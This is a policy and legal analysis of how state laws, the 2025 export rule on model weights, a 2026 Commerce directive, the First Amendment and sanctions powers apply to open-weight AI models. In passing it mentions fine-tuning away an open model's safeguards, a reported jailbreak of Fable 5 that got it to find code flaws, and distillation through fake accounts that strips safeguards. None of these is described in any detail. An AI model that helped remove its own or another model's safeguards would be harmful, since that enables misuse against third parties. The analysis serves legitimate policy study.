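Suppose an American company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, for about $170 million, and publishes the weights. The example is hypothetical because the leading open models are probably all below the threshold. A start-up with $8 million in revenue downloads the model, spends $200,000 fine-tuning it to draft contracts, and publishes the new weights. The fine-tuning uses about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly 0.1% of the original training. The table assumes that both companies operate in California and New York and that each text is in force.

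| Text | What the start-up owes | What the original developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nothing as a developer, since it is far below 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Safety protocol, tests that allow for fine-tuning, yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours; no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | Nothing, since it did not itself use 10^26 operations | Safety framework, transparency report with risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days |
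| RAISE Act | Nothing, for the same reason | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration and a share of the office's costs |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Nothing, since its revenue is below $50 million | Safety framework, transparency report, audits every six months, incident reports within 15 days |

The start-up has no duties under any of them, even though it made the last changes to the model and published the result. Legislators had good reason to exempt it, because thousands of people adapt open models and few could afford a safety team. But the start-up would also have no duties if it had spent the $200,000 removing the model's safeguards.

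Suppose someone else removed the safeguards from a developer's open-weight model, and a criminal gang then used the model to attack a power grid, causing $2 billion of damage. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sued the original developer for failing to take reasonable care, and sought damages and a fine of up to $17 million. Under the two enacted state laws, the attack might not even be a reportable incident. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", and in this case the gang was directing it. The federal draft has the same limit, but the removal of the safeguards might itself be reportable once the original developer learned of it. Ordinary criminal and negligence law would still apply to everyone involved.

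If the start-up grows, the federal draft could apply to it. With $60 million in revenue, it would still have no obligations in California or New York, because both laws count the computing power the company itself used. The draft instead covers any company above its revenue threshold that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The start-up could argue that it merely adjusted a model someone else had trained. A regulator could answer that the fine-tuned model is a new one and that the original training run counts towards its computing total. The draft's section on preemption supports the regulator's reading, since it treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result, but that definition applies only within the section. If the regulator won, $200,000 of fine-tuning would oblige the start-up to publish a transparency report and to report safety incidents.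 A company with more than $500 million in revenue that did the same work would also need a safety framework and an auditor.

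## The 2025 export rule tied to the most advanced open-weight model

The California and New York laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, where it stays unless someone changes it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a federal export rule usually known as the AI diffusion rule, started from the same number, but its threshold would have risen whenever a developer published a strong enough open model. The rule came out on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, and companies had until 15 May to comply.

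Most of the rule was about chips. It capped most countries at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips each for 2025 to 2027, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It controlled model weights through a single new entry, 4E091, in the Commerce Control List, which lists goods and technology that may need an export licence.

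### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the parameters of any model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". The count included fine-tuning and all other later training, but not collecting and selecting data. A technical note worked through the count for a simple network and arrived at the 6ND formula.

Another note covered synthetic data. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. If several unpublished models had generated the data, only the one with the most training compute counted.

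Suppose a company trained a closed model with 8 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text generated by its own earlier closed model, which had taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The total would be more than 1.3 × 10^26, so 4E091 would cover the new model. If Llama 3.1 405B had generated the text, the company would have had to add only the operations used to generate it, about two per active parameter for each token. Three trillion tokens would add 2.4 × 10^24 operations, leaving the model well below the threshold. The note would have been hard to apply to a company that distilled a rival's closed model through an API, because the company would have had to count the rival's training compute, which it had no way of knowing.

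A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any other country, unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partner countries, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and kept the weights in a facility that met strict security standards. The facility could not be in China or any of about twenty other countries of concern. BIS would normally refuse a licence for recipients headquartered outside the United States and the listed partners. An American company could store its weights in its own secure data centre in Brazil, but could not expect permission to give them to a Brazilian company. The Brazilian company could still use the model through an API, which the rule did not restrict.

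The entry also covered closed models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export controls. A German developer that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in India.

### How an open release could raise the threshold

None of this applied to open models. A note to the entry exempted any weights that had been "published", in line with export law's general exclusion for technology that is freely available to the public. The exemption had no compute limit, so a developer could publish a model trained with 10^27 operations without a licence.

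A second note exempted some closed models too. It applied to any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. An exporter had to work this out in three steps:

1. Find the most advanced published model "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods.
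3. Compare that number with the operations used to train the closed model. If the closed model used fewer, it was exempt.

"Most advanced" therefore meant having the best test results, regardless of parameter count. The exporter then had to convert those results into an amount of compute. The threshold for closed models was 10^26 or M, whichever was higher, where M is the estimate from the second step.

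The table applies this to a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Most advanced published model | M | Threshold | Closed model at 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations | About 3.8 × 10^25 or less | 10^26 | Controlled |
| Trained with 3 × 10^26, and no published method is more efficient | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Exempt |
| Trained with 3 × 10^26, but published methods could match it with 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Controlled |

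The first row describes January 2025, when Llama 3.1 405B was probably the open model with the most training compute. DeepSeek-V3 may have been more advanced, but it was trained with far less compute, so the 10^26 minimum applied whichever model counted as the most advanced.

The last two rows show why the efficiency of published methods mattered. The open model is the same in both, but the closed model is exempt from control only if no published method could match the open model using less compute. BIS added that M "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so once the threshold had reached 3 × 10^26, a more efficient method published later would not lower it.

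### Models derived from open weights

A company can download an open model, train it further and keep the result closed. The rule exempted these derivative models unless the additional training exceeded a limit. Accounts of that limit disagree, but the entry itself set it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of M, whichever was higher.

BIS caused some of the confusion by giving the first figure as 2 × 10^25 in its introduction to the rule. The correct figure is 2.5 × 10^25, because the entry is the regulation and the introduction only explains it. The limit for additional training was therefore always exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold for closed models.

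Perkins Coie and an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff in the National Law Review both give the figures 2.5 × 10^25 and 25%, but they differ on what the percentage refers to. Perkins Coie applies it to "total training" operations, and ArentFox Schiff applies it to the operations used to train the most advanced open model. ArentFox Schiff's reading is closer to the rule, but M is the compute needed to match that model with the best published methods, which may differ from the compute its developer used.

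The entry's test for derivatives doesn't include the limits of 10^25 operations or 10% given in other accounts. The only 10% in the entry is in the note on synthetic data. The rule had another 25% limit, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which restricted how far approved data centres could fine-tune a controlled model, relative to the original model's training operations.

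In January 2025 the derivative limit had no practical effect. A company starting from Llama 3.1 405B would have had to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26, the total below which no model was covered. The limit would have mattered only for open models trained with more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

A company that started from an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could have added up to 7.5 × 10^25 more and kept the result closed without needing an export licence, provided no more efficient method was available. Adding 5 × 10^25 would have brought the total to 3.5 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but the model would have been exempt as a derivative. A rival that trained a closed model from scratch with the same total would have needed a licence. The 1.4 × 10^23 operations that the start-up used to fine-tune an open model to draft contracts would have been less than 1%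 of even the lowest limit.

### Why BIS exempted open models

BIS chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold was about double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time, so no existing model was affected.

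BIS gave three reasons for not restricting open models. First, no open model was known to have passed 10^26 operations. Second, the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept private. Third, the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". As examples of who benefited, BIS mentioned small groups doing safety research, companies making translation software, and governments that wanted to examine the models for themselves.

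Some evidence supports the research benefit. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights. This shows that researchers use the models developers publish, but not whether they would need open models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because there were probably none to use.

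BIS exempted weaker closed models because it reasoned that nobody would bother to steal one if a better model was free to download. This argument is convincing, within limits. If a hostile government can already download a better model, stopping an American company from selling the weaker one to a Brazilian bank loses the company a sale without protecting anyone.

The exemption for published weights is harder to reconcile with the rest of the rule. BIS justified its strict licensing policy by warning that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights even once could have permanent access to its capabilities. Publishing the weights would give everyone that access. Under the rule, a company that could not get a licence to send a model's weights to a customer in Brazil could still lawfully publish them online.

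A company would rarely publish a model to get around the rule, since it would be giving away a very expensive product. But a company that already intended to publish did not have to test the model, wait or notify BIS. Citing NTIA's 2024 report, BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks, but like NTIA it might have learned of a danger only after the model was released.

### Who would decide which model was most advanced

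An exporter could classify its own model using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), if those opinions had been published. Otherwise, the exporter could ask BIS for a ruling. The article in the National Law Review suggested this route for anyone who found self-classification difficult.

The rule did not list the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. The entry referred to an "aggregate", while the section on requests to BIS referred to an "average". Models' scores can be very close. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, for example, had nearly the same scores on CAISI's tests outside cybersecurity.

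A tie would not have mattered much, because two equally capable models should give roughly the same M. Estimating M would have been the harder problem. It required working out how much compute a hypothetical developer would need to match a model using the best published methods, even though the model itself might have been trained differently. Even estimates of the compute developers actually used can differ widely; for Kimi K3, the high estimate is three times the low one. An error that large in M could have determined whether a company needed a licence.

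### Whether a foreign release could free American models

The rule did not require the most advanced published model to be American. If a Chinese company had published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, 4E091 would no longer have covered an American closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. This control would then not have stopped the American company from sending its weights even to China, though separate restrictions on military users and blacklisted companies would still have applied.

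Under BIS's reasoning, a Chinese company could have loosened American export controls, because once a model is public, where it was developed makes no difference to what people can do with it. The rule would have been hard to exploit, since a foreign developer could raise the threshold only by giving away a very strong model, which would also have benefited American competitors. An American company such as Meta could have raised the threshold in the same way, which would have benefited its closed-weight rivals.

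The foreign releases that followed probably would not have raised the threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, was somewhat behind the best closed models (Latent Space, 2026). It has 49 billion active parameters, so by the 6ND formula DeepSeek would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than twenty times what it used for V3. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as the leading American models of eight months earlier. If one of those had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, 4E091 would still have covered it, even though anyone could download a model about as capable.

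The same is probably true of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open model in late 2026. K3's original training was probably well below 10^26 operations. Unless the extra training for K3.1 Pro was enormous, or Moonshot kept its most important methods secret, M would be below 10^26. A threshold designed to rise with open models would therefore not have moved in almost two years, even though those models improved a great deal.

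### Whether compute was the right measure

This problem arises because BIS's wording does not match its reasoning. The introduction described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful than" the best open one, but the entry compared the number of operations used in training. The two tests give the same answer only if closed and open developers get similar results from the same compute, but BIS had noted that closed developers had better private methods.

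The mismatch could make the rule too strict, as with V4 Pro, or too lenient. Suppose the most advanced open model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and a closed developer's private methods were twice as efficient as any published ones. That developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that everyone else would need 4 × 10^26 to match. The model would be more capable than any open model, so foreign governments would have good reason to steal it, but 4E091 would not have covered it.

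BIS defended compute as "a reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that performance generally improves with compute when a model's design stays the same, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. Compute also has the advantage that a company knows how much it used. Comparing test results directly would have fitted BIS's reasoning better, but every classification would then have depended on which tests the government chose and how well it ran them.

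Neither measure corresponds closely to danger. BIS's examples of dangerous models included one that was trained on chemical or biological data and could help non-experts make weapons. Biden's 2023 order had a lower threshold for biological models, but 4E091 did not. The developer of a closed biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have had to report it under the order, but could have exported it without a licence under 4E091.

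The open model that scores highest on general benchmarks may also not be the one that matters most for security. GLM-5.3, for example, led the open models in cybersecurity but not overall. A threshold based on an average of widely used tests could have exempted closed models from export controls even if they were much better at cyberattacks than any open model.

### A rescission that left the rule on the books

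On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. Chip companies including Nvidia had opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and the department promised a replacement "in the future". The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three documents that BIS issued at the same time, all about chips, none of which replaced the control on weights.

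The announcement was legally only a press release. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether it counted as a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from 12 May, found that Commerce had published two versions, a web page in which it "announced" a rescission and a PDF in which it "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that the PDF was correct and that the diffusion rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed a formal process.

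GAO treated Commerce's announcement as two separate actions. The planned rescission was not final, so Congress had nothing to review yet, but the decision not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone. Commerce argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. GAO disagreed because the policy in practice removed licensing duties from a whole industry, and concluded that Commerce had to submit the policy to Congress before it could take effect.

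BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. According to the government's regulatory agenda, BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule's changes and issue a "more streamlined framework". The agenda did not specify which portions, so it is unclear whether a control on closed weights would have survived. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) Federal Register entry still linked the diffusion rule to an agenda item whose title began with "Rescinding".

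This leaves a small risk for companies that export closed weights. After GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury noted that the administration had not changed its policy of non-enforcement and that companies could argue they had relied on the press release. But the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law, so a company that sent a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to an Indian customer in June 2025 without a licence could in theory face a case until June 2030.

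## Whether the government may stop publication of weights

While declining to enforce the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department used older export powers against two closed models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied worldwide and covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

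According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but the government did not publish evidence that would have let outsiders judge it.

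The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick decided that suitable safeguards were in place and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The Commerce Department dropped the remaining licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 came back the next day under what Bove called a "fragile truce" (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

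### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

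Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

The law firm doubted that either ground extended that far. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners regardless of nationality or occupation. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no code or technology. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors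 thought the department lacked it.

The emerging-technology ground also had a procedural problem. The Act lets Commerce impose an interim control by informing a single company, but only for technologies it has identified through a set process. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), House members asked whether the department had skipped the required consultation with other agencies and the public.

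Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave Commerce some factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. The government's case was weaker on why that worry justified a worldwide licence requirement. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. After Commerce lifted the controls, a court had much less reason to decide that question.

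### The exclusion for published technology

The directive worked at once because Anthropic controlled every use of its models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights stayed on servers in the United States and that foreigners had access only to the models' capabilities. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 in May, the same letter in June could have closed its hosted service and stopped it from distributing the weights again, but it could not have affected the copies people already had.

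A foreigner who downloads open weights receives the technology itself, so the transfer looks much more like an export than hosted access does. But the export regulations exclude "published" technology and software, meaning technology and software available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The regulations list posting a file on a website open to everyone as one way to publish it.

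The exclusion depends on how a developer releases a model. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) noted that many open-weight models would qualify, subject to the terms of their licences. DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly qualifies because it is released under the MIT licence. Meta's original release of LLaMA to approved researchers would not have qualified, since the recipients had no right to share it. Kimi K3 is harder to classify because its licence lets people share the weights but requires some businesses to sign an agreement before using them commercially. The regulation concerns limits on distribution, not on use, so K3 probably counts as published even though it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

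The exclusion is in Commerce's own regulations, and the department has made exceptions to it before. Some published encryption software stays under export controls unless its source code is public and meets further conditions. Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun also stay under export controls when someone posts them online. The gun exception is the closer precedent for weights, because it also covers a file that a machine uses to do something dangerous. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for models above some level of cyber capability.

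Without such an exception, it is doubtful that Commerce can control the act of publishing. If the department sent an is-informed letter to an American company a week before a planned release, the licence requirement would amount to a ban on publication, because the company could not check the nationality of everyone who downloaded the file. Commerce could argue that the weights were unpublished, and therefore subject to its control, when the letter arrived. The company could answer that the regulations do not cover a release that itself makes the technology public. Under older department guidance, which supports the company's position, a scientist did not need a licence to send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign journal for publication.

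Even a lawful ban would not prevent all misuse. Another Just Security article, on export bans for software, argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to identify their users. It also argues that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States, where an American who downloads an American model has not exported it.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a middle position. Export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, Khawam argues, if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The existing rules offer several places to try:

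- **Unreleased weights.** Commerce can require a licence to send them abroad, as the diffusion rule did for some closed models.
- **Chips.** Controls on chips can slow a foreign developer's next model. They can also limit who runs the largest open models.
- **Hosted access.** A developer can refuse customers who use false accounts to copy its model by distillation. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, Commerce would have a firmer basis for requiring this.

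Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) is more sceptical of export controls. It recommends dropping those that fail to achieve their aims and relying more on the firms that provide access to models. Relying on these firms would not affect people who run downloaded copies themselves.

### Bernstein and Junger

A rule that survived these objections would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a military technology and required a licence to export it. Posting the software on the internet counted as exporting it.

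Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the mathematics. The State Department classified the program as a munition. Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*.

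The majority reasoned that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system therefore restrained speech before publication, which courts allow only with strict safeguards. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, some decisions had no deadline, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to operate a computer.

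The majority did not extend its ruling to all software, and it left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling that autumn so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is still influential, but it does not bind any court.

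Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department decided that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but needed one to post the same chapter online. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas.

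The court did not rule that Junger could post the programs. It held that source code is also functional, and that a judge must consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back to a lower court to reconsider under the relaxed rules. Unlike *Bernstein*, *Junger* remains binding precedent, though only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit.

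### Whether weights are expression

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that these cases do not help developers much. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights are mainly instructions to a machine. A programmer can read Snuffle's source code to see how it works, but nobody can learn much by reading the numbers in gpt-oss-120b. On this view, weights are closer to object code, which the *Bernstein* majority did not rule on.

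The comparison with object code is weakened by the fact that the First Amendment can protect a file people cannot read. A digital film is also a long list of numbers that makes sense only when a machine plays it. Lawfare has published an argument that language models should be treated as "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for NTIA's consultation, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

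But a film's message is chosen before anyone watches it, while a model's output depends on what its user asks. The same weights can produce a poem or working attack code. Barthold's argument about outputs is therefore not enough to show that the weights are speech. It does give users a claim of their own, since a government ban on all capable writing tools would burden the people who write with them, even if the tools themselves expressed nothing.

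Developers' best claim may be that publishing weights is partly expressive, especially in science. Publishing weights alongside a paper lets others check its findings, and researchers who study the inner workings of models can extract some meaning from the numbers. A company that releases weights as a product, with a licence and a price list for hosting, has a weaker claim, even if the file is identical.

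A law could avoid most of this dispute by restricting only a dangerous model's weights, leaving its developer free to publish the paper, the ideas and the training methods. *Junger* shows the difficulty with drawing the line there. Commerce allowed the printed chapter but not the electronic one, and the court still found that the electronic code was protected speech.

### What the government would have to prove

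How a court classified weights would determine how hard the restriction was to defend.

| Standard | When it would apply | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Publishing weights is not speech at all | A legitimate aim and a reasonable way of pursuing it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Publication is partly expressive, but the rule targets what the model can do | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a burden on speech not much greater than the aim requires |
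| Strict scrutiny | The rule targets the ideas a model expresses | A compelling aim and the least restrictive way to achieve it |

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a ban on sharing dangerous weights would be lawful because it would target what the weights do, and courts have upheld such limits even for source code. In 2001, for example, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but treated the order as a limit on what the program did. The opposing argument is that weights are pure speech, so a ban would face strict scrutiny, which few restrictions survive.

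Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule based on cyber or biological capability. That would let them avoid deciding how expressive weights are. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in January 2025, when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. A rule against models that repeat Chinese propaganda would be much harder to defend, because it would single out a political message.

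The TikTok ruling gives the government less support for restricting open weights than for restricting apps. An app sends data to its operator, but a downloaded model can run offline. The government would therefore need a justification other than data collection, such as hidden flaws in the model or its usefulness to attackers.

The government would also need evidence that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them directly, as the Sixth Circuit required in *Junger*. Marginal risk would therefore become a legal question as well as a policy one. If an equally capable Chinese model were already free to download, the government would struggle to show that blocking an American one prevented many attacks. It would have a stronger case against the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability, though it would have less evidence of actual harm.

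### Safeguards for a licensing system

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible because the protections would give the system a better chance of being upheld if a court later decided that weights were speech, and developers would have had a fairer process even if it decided they were not.

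The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the censor had to decide within a short, fixed time. To block a film, the censor had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. The *Bernstein* majority applied this test to encryption licences. The Supreme Court has since held that permit systems that apply regardless of content, such as those for events in parks, do not need all these steps but still need clear standards that a court can review.

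A clear standard for weights would mean a published test and a score that triggers refusal of a licence, so that a developer could predict the result. The deadline for the decision would also matter, because at the pace open models have been improving, a six-month wait could use up most of a model's commercial life. But a very short deadline might not leave testers enough time to fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

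The June directive had none of these features. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", and Anthropic had to stop before it could contest the requirement. Adding real court review would be hard without Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's licensing decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies. A developer can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department exceeded its powers.

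### Powers over foreign models

Export controls mainly govern what leaves the country, so they are a poor way to keep a foreign model out. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025. American companies then needed a licence to send Zhipu most controlled technology, but Americans could still download its GLM models.

Supply-chain rules for information technology restrict foreign technology coming into the United States. Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, lets the Commerce Department block or set conditions on transactions in technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. The rules count installing and using a product as a transaction. In 2024 the department used them to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and to stop the company from updating existing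 copies, but it did not punish people who kept using the software.

Unlike antivirus software, which soon becomes useless without updates, a model keeps working. A similar order against Kimi K3.1 Pro could stop American cloud companies from hosting it, platforms such as Hugging Face from distributing it, and businesses from building it into products. The order could in theory also forbid private use, but officials would have no practical way to find most copies on people's own machines.

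The president has wider powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main legal basis for sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can freeze a foreign company's property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Sanctions on Moonshot AI could stop Americans from paying for its hosted service or signing the commercial agreement that K3's licence requires of some businesses.

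The supply-chain rules might not cover free downloads of model weights. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so they are subject to its exception for "information or informational materials". The Act bars the president from restricting the import or export of such materials, even indirectly, whatever their format. Its examples include books, films, photographs and compact discs. In 2020, two federal courts relied partly on this exception to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, because the app carried its users' videos and other material.

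No decision on videos settles whether a file of weights is exempt under the Act. The words "regardless of format" favour a developer, and a list of numbers is information in the everyday sense. But everything on the Act's list conveys something to a person, whereas weights are used to run a machine. If every digital file were exempt, Commerce could not have banned Kaspersky's software. A court might well follow *Junger* and find that weights do both, but the Act, unlike the First Amendment, has no middle standard for such material, which must be either exempt or not.

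Americans could also raise the First Amendment. An American court would not enforce free-speech rights for a Chinese company in China, but in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail from abroad. If weights are speech, a researcher in the United States who wanted to study K3.1 Pro could make a similar claim.

Both powers also require a foreign interest in the property or transaction. The government can easily show one when an American company signs a contract with Moonshot. It is harder to show when one American gives another a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the MIT licence lets anyone share the model without paying or asking DeepSeek. Courts read "any interest" broadly, so DeepSeek's copyright in the weights, if it has one, might be enough. Moonshot's stricter licence terms, which protect its revenue, give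 the government a better argument and could make its model easier to ban.

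## The 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models

Trump administration officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in 2025 and again in July 2026, but neither effort had led to a general ban by early December 2026. Much of the American technology industry joined the debate, which was often confused because supporters of restrictions had different concerns. Some worried about anything made in China, some about the copying of American models, and some about what criminals could do with any powerful downloadable model.

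### The House inquiry and the distillation bill

Congress first tried to limit what the government buys. In December 2025, Representatives John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on China and on homeland security, and colleagues asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek and 16 other firms as Chinese military companies. A listing would limit the Pentagon's contracts with them. The annual defence act that Congress passed that month also required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

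On 29 April 2026, the chairmen then wrote to two American companies, Airbnb and Anysphere, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was "fast and cheap". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had reportedly built its Composer 2 model on an open model from Moonshot AI. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that the chairmen asked the companies why they had picked these models and about their contact with the Chinese developers, and wanted the employees responsible to attend a briefing.

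Moolenaar warned that Chinese law could force developers to hand over Americans' data and that their models contained hidden vulnerabilities. Garbarino feared long-term dependence on a rival's technology. The chairmen also cited estimates that Chinese models had grown from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% a year later.

Alibaba would receive messages from Airbnb's customers only if Airbnb used Alibaba's API, not if it ran Qwen on its own servers. The inquiry covered both arrangements, and the chairmen did not distinguish between them in their announcement.

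They also complained about distillation. They accepted that the technique could be legitimate, but objected to companies that used fake accounts and proxy networks to copy American models, then released the results without the original safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), with Moolenaar as a cosponsor, to protect "closed-source, American-owned" models. Under the bill, federal agencies would identify foreign entities that illicitly extract a model's technical features. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would put these entities on a public list of attackers. The government could then add them to Commerce's Entity List or impose sanctions.

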